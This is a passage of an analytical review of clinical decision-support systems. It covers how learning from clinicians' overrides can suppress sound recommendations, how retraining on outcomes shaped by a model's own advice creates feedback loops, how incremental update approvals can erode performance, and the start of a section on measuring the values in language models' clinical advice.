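A second program has to infer the type of each override, because clinicians do not label them. It uses what the clinician did instead, the clinician's earlier overrides, how skilled colleagues respond to the same advice, and any reason the clinician selected from a menu. For example, switching to a different drug of the same class suggests context or judgement, while abandoning the whole plan suggests protocol or capability. Because many overrides have mixed causes, the program gives each type a probability.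 Its classifications depend on the estimates of reward and skill, and those estimates depend on the classifications. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that all three will converge.

### How a sound recommendation disappears

Singh and colleagues imagine 50 clinicians who receive the advice to start an SGLT2 inhibitor. Experienced internists override it 15% of the time and early-career nurse practitioners 80% of the time. The paper gives 55% both for mid-career nurse practitioners and for the whole group. A group of ten internists, 24 mid-career nurses and 16 early-career nurses fits these rates. If each of them sees the recommendation 20 times, the system collects 1,000 responses:

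| Group | Accept | Override | Log-odds of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced internists | 170 | 30 | +1.73 |
| Mid-career nurse practitioners | 216 | 264 | −0.20 |
| Early-career nurse practitioners | 64 | 256 | −1.39 |
| Everyone | 450 | 550 | −0.20 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of acceptances divided by overrides, so they are positive when clinicians accept more often than they override. A naive system sets *β* to 1 for everyone, so the formula makes the log-odds equal the difference in reward. From the pooled responses, the system scores the drug 0.20 below referral and stops recommending it. From the internists' responses alone, it would have scored the drug 1.73 above referral.

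Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. The system stops making correct but difficult recommendations because many clinicians lack the skill or support to follow them and override them instead. This affects the treatments for which good advice could help most, since clinicians rarely need help with what they already find easy. It can also cause value drift, because the designers wanted to keep patients out of hospital, but the retrained system would favour whatever its users were comfortable doing.

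The example depends on Singh and colleagues' assumption that the drug is the right choice. They infer from the internists' figures that the recommendation is correct in about 85% of the cases where it appears. But experienced doctors can also accept bad advice, so their acceptance rate measures how often they agree, not the share of patients who benefit.

### Estimating skill and reward together

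The proposed remedy alternates between two estimates:

1. Keep the reward scores fixed and measure how well they predict each clinician's responses in one area of medicine. The better the prediction, the higher the clinician's skill estimate.
2. Keep the skill estimates fixed and refit the reward scores, giving more weight to the responses of skilled clinicians.
3. Repeat both steps as new responses arrive.

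The paper suggests updating skill weekly and reward monthly, with a full re-estimation every quarter.

Weighting clinicians' responses differently can keep the system recommending the heart-failure drug, if the weights differ enough. If an internist's response counts as 1, a mid-career nurse's as 0.5 and an early-career nurse's as 0.25, the weighted totals are 294 acceptances and 226 overrides, and the system keeps recommending the drug. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the totals are about 416 acceptances and 472 overrides, and the system stops recommending it. Singh and colleagues do not say how much the weights should differ.

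The starting point matters even more. For the first four to eight weeks, the design takes recommendations from guidelines, weights all overrides equally and roughly estimates clinicians' skill from their credentials and experience. Suppose the maker first fits the reward scores to these equally weighted responses. The drug scores below referral, so the model predicts that clinicians will override a recommendation for it. This prediction is right for 80% of the early-career nurses' responses, 55% of the mid-career nurses' and only 15% of the internists'. If those percentages become the new weights, the nurses who avoided the drug are treated as the experts, and the log-odds fall from −0.20 to about −0.60.

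Suppose the maker starts with weights that favour the internists. The model then predicts acceptance, which matches 85% of the internists' responses, 45% of the mid-career nurses' and 20% of the early-career nurses'. Using these percentages as the new weights gives log-odds of +0.26, so the drug stays. In this simplified version, repeating the steps changes neither answer. The same 1,000 responses can support opposite recommendations, depending on which group the starting weights favour.

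Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in experiments with simulated experts. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, they used almost the same formula but let an expert's weight become negative, so that the system reverses the answers of someone who is consistently wrong. When training began with neutral scores, the system learned the correct ranking in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one who consistently favoured the worse option, but in none with one reliable expert and three consistently wrong ones. With ten experts, the result switched when the two groups were equal in size. The data fit a ranking and its exact reverse equally well, as long as the system also reverses whom it trusts, so the majority at the start decides which one the system learns.

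Most clinicians who override the heart-failure drug are right about some things, but their refusals of this recommendation are consistent and outnumber acceptances. Elsewhere in their paper, Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 clinicians refuse the drug because they doubt their skill. Hosseini and colleagues' method chose the wrong side under these conditions.

Measuring skill over a wider area of medicine is of limited help. Suppose a nurse practitioner follows good advice on nine common decisions about heart failure but avoids starting this drug. Her score for the whole area will be high, so the system will give her refusal of the drug nearly full weight. A score for starting this drug alone would avoid that problem, but it would be based on the same refusals that the system is meant to interpret.

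The formula also fits these nurses badly. Because *β* is always positive, it implies that even the least skilled clinician will accept the better of two options at least half the time, so it cannot produce the 20% acceptance rate in the example if the drug is better. The formula treats a lack of skill as random error, but a nurse who has never started a drug will tend to avoid it consistently. A separate term for how hard an action is to carry out would describe this behavior better. The system would then have to estimate how much of each refusal came from difficulty and how much from doubts about the drug.

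*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no record of an agent's behaviour, however complete, determines a unique split between what the agent wants and how well it pursues it. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, because some simple explanations are badly wrong. If nurses refuse to give a drug that the system recommends, the drug may be good and the nurses nervous, or the drug may be overused and the nurses right to be careful. The refusals are equally consistent with both explanations. To choose between them, the system's maker has to assume something about who is likely to be right or what counts as a good result. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because observation alone cannot supply them.

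### When good judgement looks like a lack of skill

The method infers skill from agreement with the model, so it can underrate a clinician who disagrees for good reasons. Suppose an experienced doctor looks after many people who barely eat or drink. SGLT2 inhibitors make patients pass more urine and can leave such people dehydrated. The record doesn't show how much they drink, so the system recommends the drug for 100 of her patients. She correctly refuses it for 60 of them.

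The model predicted acceptance in all 100 cases and was right in 40, so her skill estimate is low. The program that sorts overrides also treats a refusal as stronger evidence of a lack of skill when most highly rated colleagues accept the same advice. Her refusals then have little effect on the reward scores. The system may also start sending her checklists on how to begin the drug, and her supervisor may see her on a list of clinicians with a skill gap. Singh and colleagues propose both features to support staff.

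Her colleague who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought would score far better, since the model predicts her responses almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues recognise the danger of uncritical acceptance, but expect the system to detect it once it has enough outcomes to show that her acceptances are unrelated to good results. Until then, her acceptances reinforce whatever the system already recommends.

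Weighting by skill can also strengthen a bias that the highest-rated clinicians share. If experienced doctors in a region undertreat people who fall, the system will learn this habit faster than it would if it weighted all clinicians equally. Singh and colleagues call this "amplification bias" and suggest comparing the model with guidelines and other sites. They also warn that a respected clinician's overrides could teach the system to give minority patients different advice from other patients with the same condition. Their design includes no fairness constraint, and they say it needs one before anyone deploys it at scale.

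### Advice that clinicians no longer see

Once a system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so their new responses will not reveal whether dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues give the example of an organisation that has taught its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override advice to refer, the system learns to give it less often, and a small group of patients who need a cardiologist go without one. When these patients get worse, their records show only that their heart failure deteriorated, with nothing to connect this to the missing advice.

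The usual measures would all look good. Clinicians would override less often because the system had stopped giving advice they disliked. The reward model would predict their responses well, and the skill estimates would stabilize.

This problem makes a temporary error much harder to reverse. Suppose the clinic in the heart-failure example later hires a pharmacist who helps the nurse practitioners start SGLT2 inhibitors. Most of them might now accept the recommendation, but the system no longer makes it. The recommendation's low score dates from before they had help, and it will stay low unless someone intervenes.

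Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally bringing back low-scoring recommendations, auditing the system against guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending. The first measure would show clinicians some advice that the model rates as poor, and many clinicians already ignore alerts. This drawback seems acceptable for a treatment that guidelines strongly support. The maker could also bring such a recommendation back first for clinicians who have the skill or support to act on it. Tracking dropped recommendations doesn't interrupt anyone, so a hospital has little reason not to do it.

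For makers who cannot build the whole design, the paper suggests weighting overrides by the clinician's experience or credentials and watching whether the advice moves towards easier actions. This would probably catch the loss of the heart-failure drug, though it assumes that senior staff are right.

### Checking the system against patient outcomes

Because their method could learn the clinicians' shared biases, Singh and colleagues test the finished reward model on held-out cases with known patient outcomes. If the actions it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes, they reject the model and start again with stronger assumptions about which clinicians are skilled. They don't use outcomes in training, so that the check remains separate from the clinicians' judgements.

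The check is useful for common decisions with clear results. If a clinic stopped using an effective drug and admissions rose, a careful comparison could reveal the problem. The check is much less useful to the doctor whose patients barely eat or drink. Such patients are a small share of the total, so a model that gives bad advice about them can still do well on average. The check also measures the model as a whole and does not show that this doctor deserved a higher score.

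A simple comparison of outcomes could even count against her. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 patients eat and drink normally, and 10% of them go into hospital if they take the drug, compared with 13% if they do not. The drug harms the other 500, of whom 35% go into hospital if they take it and 30% if they do not. Clinicians sensibly give the drug to 400 of the first group and only 100 of the second. Of the 500 patients on the drug, 75 (15%) go into hospital, compared with 133 (27%) of the 500 who are not on it. The drug seems to cut admissions by almost half, so every refusal looks like a mistake, even though 400 of them were right.

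This is confounding, in which patients who get a treatment differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their outcomes. Singh and colleagues say that their check depends on statistical methods that address confounding, such as comparing patients who were equally likely to receive the drug. Those methods generally adjust only for recorded information, so they can't account for what clinicians know when they override because of something the record leaves out. A hospital could get a fairer test by randomly choosing which clinicians see a recommendation, though rare harms might still take years to detect.

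Many outcomes are also missing, some because patients change insurers or get treated elsewhere. Records usually include deaths and hospital admissions, but they often omit a slow loss of strength or a worse quality of life. Singh and colleagues admit that their check is weakest for gradual decline, which the system is partly meant to prevent. When nobody receives a treatment any more, there are no recent outcomes to compare. Retraining on outcomes creates a further problem if the system's advice has already altered them by changing who gets treated.

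Someone also has to decide which outcomes count. Singh and colleagues favour contracts like ACCESS, a US government programme that pays clinics when patients reach a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within a year. They argue that a system trained under such contracts will serve patients better than one trained where clinics are paid for each visit. That is plausible, but a payer's target is only a proxy for what patients value. A patient who accepts slightly high blood pressure to avoid dizziness may have made a good choice, but the result would count as a failure under the contract.

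### Other ways to judge whose overrides to trust

Singh and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to separate the competence of the people giving feedback from their preferences when training a reward model, but related methods are older. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) had already described learning from teachers whose reliability varies by person and by question. Methods that estimate workers' reliability together with the scores of the items they compare go back to a 2013 model called Crowd-BT, according to *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Singh and colleagues mainly add the application to clinical overrides, with different types of override changing different parts of the system.

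Tests outside medicine suggest that estimating reliability helps most when many answers are bad. Shejole and colleagues used about 250,000 judgements by 4,091 online workers on which of two faces looked older. Accounting for workers' reliability raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%, but it made a large difference after they added simulated workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers. They could measure accuracy because they knew the real ages of the people pictured. Hospitals don't have known correct answers for most treatment decisions, and their clinicians are more likely to share a habit than to answer at random.

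Skill estimates are also less reliable when people choose between only two options. *REALM* (2026) tested a method that learns one expertise score for each person who labels training data. The method ranked people correctly throughout, but on a set of questions with two possible answers, it estimated one person's score at 0.28 when the true score was 0.9. Accepting or rejecting advice is close to a two-way choice. Singh and colleagues use the size of the skill estimates as well as their order, so such errors could change which recommendations are kept. Recording what clinicians do when they reject advice should help, because it gives the system more than two responses to learn from.

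One alternative is to measure skill separately. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the system knows in advance how often each teacher makes mistakes. A hospital could estimate those error rates by testing clinicians on sample cases where independent specialists have already agreed on the answer. The doctor with the dehydrated patients could then show her skill without having to agree with the model. The test would take staff time and would reflect any bias the specialists share. It might also miss the nurse practitioner's difficulty, because he would know the right answer and still hesitate to start the drug alone.

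The hospital can also ask clinicians for their reasons. Singh and colleagues want this to take one or two clicks, with options such as "patient preference" or "not comfortable initiating". The answers would distinguish the nervous nurse from the doctor who knows her patients are dehydrated, if both answer honestly. But the paper proposes a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have skill gaps. A nurse who expects his supervisor to see his answer has a reason to choose "patient preference" over "not comfortable initiating". To get honest answers, a hospital would probably have to keep them out of performance reviews.

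## Models and simulations of feedback through patient outcomes

Patient outcomes may depend on what the software advised, although they seem a safer basis for retraining than clinicians' overrides because a patient's survival does not depend on what anyone thinks of the software. A high score prompts a doctor to treat, the treatment changes what happens to the patient, and the result goes into the records that the maker uses to retrain or judge the model, which creates a feedback loop. Suppression bias sets in when clinicians reject good advice, but this loop results from advice that they follow, so it can arise even where all the staff are skilled and cooperative.

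### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction can bring about the outcome it forecasts, or prompt treatment that makes the prediction look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of each.

In the self-fulfilling example, a hospital offers extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine does the work of a patient's failing lungs or heart. ECMO takes a lot of staff and equipment and often causes complications, so the hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO and the patient dies. The same happens to similar patients until 2025, when the maker retrains the model on the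 new records and the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital cannot tell from its records whether these patients would now survive with it.

This loop changes values as well as accuracy. The 10% threshold is a judgement about when treatment is futile, and a doctor or family who thinks a 9% chance is worth taking can argue against it. Once retraining lowers the estimate to 0%, even someone who would accept a 2% chance has no grounds to object. The disagreement about values ends because the estimate changed, although nobody decided that transplant patients should never get ECMO.

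In the self-defeating example, a model warns that a ward patient with sepsis is likely to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds. Over many patients, fewer drops occur than the model predicted, so it seems to overestimate risk. More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate, and the hospital may abandon it or "correct" it.

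A hypothetical example shows how such a correction can undo the benefit. Suppose some patients have a 40% risk of a serious complication if untreated, a drug halves this risk, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first version of the model was trained on untreated patients and correctly predicts 40%, so doctors treat these patients and 20% have the complication. When the maker retrains the model on that year's records, it predicts 20%. The patients now fall below the threshold, so doctors stop treating them and their risk returns to 40%.

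The next retraining brings the prediction back to 40%, and the cycle starts again. Training on all the years together doesn't stop the cycle. The average of 40% and 20% is 30%, which is not above the threshold, so the patients go untreated. Their 40% complication rate then raises the average to 33%, and treatment resumes.

The threshold stayed the same in this example, and each version was accurate for the patients it was trained on. But the first version predicted the risk without the drug and the second predicted the risk with it, and doctors used both predictions to decide who needed the drug. The feedback loop therefore changed who got treated, whereas it would have changed only the score if doctors had kept treating these patients out of habit. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how, in general, a score that drives treatment becomes one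 of the causes of the outcome, and a new score that replaces it will be miscalibrated.

### Harm that accuracy measures miss

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simple setting, that a model can harm patients and still predict accurately after a hospital installs it. Checking the model's accuracy after installation can therefore fail to reveal the harm.

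Their example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to ease their symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit and gives it to patients who gain nothing from it.

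Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre has 100 patients of each type. When it treated everyone, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 25 of the second group survive. For a model that sorts patients into two groups, the AUC is

AUC = ½ · [ P(slow-growing | survived) + P(fast-growing | died) ].

Before the change, this measure is ½ · (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60. Afterwards it is ½ · (60/85 + 75/115), or about 0.68, so the model appears to have improved even though fifteen more patients have died.

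The proof also uses the fact that only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. If the group with the worse outlook loses a treatment that helped, fewer of its patients survive and more die. That group then accounts for a larger share of all deaths, and the other group for a larger share of all survivors. Both terms in the formula rise, so the AUC must rise too.

The result depends on several assumptions. The model uses one yes-or-no feature to predict a yes-or-no outcome and guide a yes-or-no treatment. Before its installation, either everyone or no one got the treatment. Afterwards one group gets it and the other does not, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the direction in which the AUC moves reveals whether the model did harm, provided one also knows the earlier policy and whom the model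 selects for treatment:

| Whom the model selects | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers a typical warning system, which directs a new preventive treatment to high-risk patients. If the treatment works, the AUC falls, because these patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's. A hospital that removed the model because its AUC fell would lose a tool that was helping patients.

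In numerical experiments that did not assume unusually strong treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. But most real models use many features, and doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. The researchers leave such cases to future work and recommend the table only for judging models that hospitals have already installed without a proper test.

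They also prove a result about calibration. For any group of patients, the change in the observed risk is

(change in the share treated) × (effect of the treatment on risk).

A model that was calibrated before installation stays calibrated only if this product is zero for every group, which means that treatment either did not change or changed only where it makes no difference. In the invented example with the 40% risk, the model lost its calibration because the drug worked. A rule that requires calibration to stay constant would therefore favour models with no effect on patients.

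In the radiotherapy example, the centre wanted to spare patients side effects that brought them no benefit, but using the model had the opposite effect. This happened as soon as the centre started using the model, so it is not yet a change over time. However, staff might not look into it if the model's accuracy figures were good, and retraining would reinforce it, because the new records would show even shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours.

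### Simulated retraining on hospital records

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations on the records of 130,000 patients from two US hospital systems to estimate how much retraining might damage a model. *Annals of Internal Medicine* later published the work, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

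In their first simulation, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. The researchers split the records into ten periods, trained the model on one period and simulated its use in the next. For a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, they changed the record from "died" to "survived", as if the warning had saved them. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. After each update, they reset the alert threshold so the model would detect 90% of deaths.

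Even when warnings saved only 5% of these patients, one round of retraining lowered the AUC to 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model retrained on unaltered records. Specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which is about 730 false alarms instead of 560 per 1,000 patients who would survive anyway. Performance fell mostly in the first two or three rounds, then levelled off. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

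These figures depend partly on a second assumption. Vaid and colleagues assumed that staff would neglect some patients with low scores, so they changed 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk from "survived" to "died". If one patient in ten dies, this alters about as many records as saving 5% of correctly flagged patients. The simulated neglect may help explain why average specificity across all rounds fell by 12 points (from 0.60 to 0.48) when the share saved rose from zero to 5%, but only another 7 points (to 0.41) when the share rose to 50%. The researchers say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

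Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, based their assumptions on CHARTwatch, which since 2020 has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented the outcome, then simulated retraining at a range of prevention rates. A rate of about 10% matched CHARTwatch best. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the losses added up over time. This effect is much smaller than the one Vaid and colleagues found, so the size of the problem seems to depend heavily on the model and the setting.

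In these simulations, feedback mostly reduces accuracy, but hospitals must still decide who bears the resulting harm. Vaid and colleagues held the share of deaths predicted at 90%, so the loss of accuracy produced more false alarms. A ward that could not answer so many alarms would have to raise the alarm threshold and miss more dying patients. If software raised the threshold automatically, the balance between false alarms and missed deaths would change without anyone choosing it.

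One model can also alter the records used to train another. In their second simulation, Vaid and colleagues modelled a hospital that used one model to prevent kidney injury and later built a new one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training records, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A supplier could therefore train a model on records altered by another company's product without knowing the product was in use.

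The third simulation ran the kidney and mortality models side by side. Whenever staff acted on one model's prediction, the simulation counted the other's as invalid because the patient's condition had changed. Acting on 10% of correct warnings invalidated 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions out of 23,053. At 75%, the numbers rose to 5,841 and 6,962. The share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. Treating every such prediction as worthless probably overstates the effect, since many treatments alter a patient's risk only slightly. The problem is out-of-date information rather than a change in values, and the proposed remedy is to issue new predictions after every change in treatment.

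Retraining did less damage when the researchers either gave the model data on which patients had received treatment because of a prediction or left those patients out of the training data. Neither method fully restored performance, and specificity in the first simulation stayed low. Both methods require the hospital to record which predictions its staff acted on. Leaving these patients out also removes many of the sickest, who are already a minority in most medical datasets.

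### Mistakes that the records confirm

In most of these simulated cases, the model was right but looked wrong because treatment succeeded. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies how mistaken predictions can appear to be confirmed. For example, a model may mistakenly predict that an intensive-care patient will die, leading doctors to switch from trying to cure the patient to keeping them comfortable. The patient then dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. Retraining on that record teaches the model to repeat the mistake with similar patients, and after enough updates it is largely predicting the effects of its own advice.

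Adam and colleagues tested this on about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care stays that Vaid and colleagues also used. Their model predicted death within 48 hours. They updated it on each year's records and tested it on the next year's. In most experiments they assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death came true.

The results depended heavily on the alert threshold. Developers often choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On these records, that threshold wrongly flagged 19% of the patients who would have survived. A stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 9% had a slightly lower F1 score at the start but gave better predictions in the long run. More complex models deteriorated faster when the error rate was high, because they could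 fit the false outcomes more closely.

Clinicians who reject some of the bad advice slow the model's deterioration. A model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, but whose mistakes clinicians corrected half the time, deteriorated less than one that wrongly flagged 10% and whose advice they always followed. The simulated clinicians corrected mistakes at random, including those made with the highest confidence, while a stricter threshold removed only borderline cases. Real clinicians are unlikely to correct mistakes at random. If they question a prediction of death for a young patient but accept it for an old one, the false deaths will build up among old patients.

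Error amplification can change values because it affects which patients doctors stop trying to save. Raising the threshold protects the model against this amplification, but that choice also involves values because it means missing more of the patients who are dying. Adam and colleagues recommend asking clinicians and others affected what the lowest acceptable performance is, then choosing only among thresholds that meet it.

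This deterioration is hard to see from inside the hospital, because performance measured against the recorded outcomes can look stable or even improve. A silent trial, in which the model runs without showing its predictions to clinicians, cannot reveal the problem either, since nobody acts on them. In an earlier study, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) found that the AUC was misleading when such feedback loops were present and that the false positive rate was more reliable. They also found that a model was more vulnerable to these loops when it was updated continuously in small steps than when it was refitted on all the data.

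### Small updates that add up

Leaving a model alone is not always safer than updating it. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) note that performance can degrade substantially as patients and their surroundings change, but that updates also carry risks. One of these risks arises even when every update passes a test and the records are accurate.

Drug regulators sometimes approve a new drug if it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) investigated whether rules for approving software updates could have the same effect.

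In their simulations, an update was acceptable if sensitivity and specificity were each no more than five percentage points worse than before and at least one of them was better. Suppose a model starts with 79% for both. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second does the reverse. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both sensitivity and specificity to 77.75%.

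Feng and colleagues simulated a maker who kept proposing such updates, and used a statistical test to approve or reject each one. When the test compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, about nine updates were approved on average, and both measures ended near 0.72. A model that was never updated stayed at 0.79. Both measures stayed at about 0.78 when the test compared each proposal with every version approved so far and limited the number of mistaken approvals over time.

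Comparing proposals only with the original version also worked in that simulation, but it failed when the proposals alternately improved and deteriorated. Once the model had become much better than the original, it could get worse again under this rule. When every proposal was a real improvement, average sensitivity was about 0.76 under the strictest rules, compared with 0.79 if the maker could release every update immediately.

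In these simulations, bio-creep reduced only accuracy, since the final model was worse on both measures. But the same approval rule would permit a change in values. Suppose that each update lowers sensitivity by four percentage points and raises specificity by four, and that each passes when compared with the previous version. After four updates, a model that began at 80% for both has a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 96%. It misses 36 of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 20, but raises fewer false alarms. A comparison with the original version would have blocked the second update. Afdideh and colleagues' release rules approved two versions of a sepsis model with different balances between missed cases and false alarms, which shows that an approval process can let at least one such step through.

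The protection that Feng and colleagues propose also has limits. They mostly assumed that the patient population would stay the same. When they let the relative merits of the models change repeatedly, their stricter rule did slightly worse than never updating at all; its average sensitivity was 0.69, compared with 0.71. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier guarantee holds only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, and explores rules for data whose distribution changes.

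Approval tests for updates also need reliable data on outcomes. Feng and colleagues point out that for a blood test that predicts cancer, the true outcome may be impossible to measure, because the result affects what doctors and patients do next. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the prediction leads to the patient's death, an approval test will count the prediction as correct. An update that makes this mistake more often could therefore pass.

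### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

The weakness in both the self-fulfilling and self-defeating examples is that the model predicts what will happen without specifying the treatment. One remedy is prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen to a patient under each available treatment. In the invented example with the 40% risk, such a model would predict a 40% risk without the drug and 20% with it. Once doctors started using the drug, new records would confirm the 20% figure and leave the 40% figure unchanged. Patients' predicted risk would not fall below a treatment threshold just because treatment had worked.

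This approach also addresses the mistaken assumption, behind many thresholds, that a patient's risk shows how much they would benefit from treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, yet worthwhile for a stem-cell transplant patient with an equally high risk of death. Estimating each patient's survival both with and without ECMO would show this difference, which a single survival estimate does not.

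Ideally, the estimates come from large randomised trials that recorded detailed patient information before treatment. Estimates from ordinary records are subject to the same confounding that weakens Singh and colleagues' outcome check. One method gives extra weight to patients who received a treatment that people like them rarely receive, to make the treated and untreated groups comparable, but it can adjust only for what the records contain.

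A hospital that has refused ECMO to every transplant patient since 2020 has no recent outcomes for such patients on ECMO to adjust. It would need results from a trial, from another hospital with a different policy, or from patients it exempted from its rule. Prediction under intervention therefore works best if a hospital adopts it before the feedback loop leaves it without such outcomes.

Testing these models is harder too, because no patient receives both treatments. Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test for any model that guides treatment. In such a trial, wards or hospitals are randomly assigned to use the model or not, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. This can reveal harm that the AUC does not show. But the trial may take years, and by the time it ends, patients and clinical practice may have changed and the system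 may have been updated several times since the version tested.

Even if a model predicted every outcome correctly, the hospital would still have to make a value judgment about whom to treat. Suppose that only one ECMO machine is free, and that it would raise one patient's chance of survival from 5% to 20% or another's from 50% to 60%. The first patient would gain more, but the second would be more likely to survive. Prediction under intervention makes this choice visible and keeps retraining from settling it without anyone noticing.

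### Where simulation stops

The results of these simulations depend most on numbers that the researchers had to assume. Vaid and colleagues did not know what share of warnings prevented a death, so they tried values from zero to 75%. Adam and colleagues usually assumed that clinicians followed every prediction. The CHARTwatch team's survey brought its assumptions closer to practice, but it covered 100 alerts at one hospital, and judging whether an alert prevented a patient's decline still involves some guesswork.

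Simulated clinicians also behave the same way throughout a simulation. In a real hospital, a specialist might read about better ECMO results in transplant patients and insist on an exception. A developer might notice that a retrained model gives lower risks to clearly ill patients and decide not to release it. People can also make things worse, such as by checking predictions less carefully once they trust the system. These simulations cannot show whether people more often correct the problem or worsen it.

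These simulations also cannot show how often such loops occur. In them, someone regularly retrains the model on records its own advice has affected, but most authorised devices are locked and many hospital models have no plan for updating. A locked model can still produce a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, but its predictions will not fall from 9% to 0% until someone releases a new version.

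A simulation can show how many patients lose a treatment, but not whether clinicians would endorse the change on reflection. Doctors who learned that their model had stopped recommending ECMO for transplant patients might be appalled or conclude that ECMO machines do more good for other patients.

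## Tests of the values in language models' clinical advice

A hospital can look up a risk score's alert threshold and debate it. A language-model assistant usually has no single setting that determines how its advice balances longer life against comfort, or safety against a patient's wishes. Researchers have to infer that balance from its responses to value vignettes, which are written clinical cases in which two values conflict.

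### The balance a model starts with

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, 2026), an article in the journal *NEJM AI*, describes a young woman in hospital with heart complications of anorexia. She refuses oral supplements and has eaten no more over the past 24 hours, but her weight is stable. The question is whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Clinicians split almost evenly: 47% emphasised her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models also divided. Some recommended forcing treatment, others deferred to her or advised watchful waiting, and some mentioned legal liability. The article proposes a label that would disclose the values in each clinical AI tool, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

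A single case can show that models differ but gives little evidence of why. A recommendation to place the tube may reflect a tendency to give autonomy little weight, or only the view that severe anorexia impairs a person's choices about food. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across 50 cases. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She could survive intensive care, but perhaps with severe disability. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment, while several clinicians think further procedures would be disproportionate. The doctor must either continue ventilation or remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable.

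OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and labelled each option by whether it promotes, violates or does not affect four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts with their labels and rejected 60, often because the decision depended on clinical evidence rather than values. Of the 50 cases they kept, they edited 24 and changed the labels in 18.

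In January 2026 the researchers gave each case ten times to 12 models, instructing them to answer as an experienced physician and choose one option. Twenty-five US physicians answered the same cases. Neither the models nor these 25 physicians saw the labels.

To infer values from these choices, the method counts "promotes" as +1, "violates" as −1 and no effect as 0. For case *i* and principle *v*, Δᵢᵥ is the first option's number minus the second's. The researchers then fit

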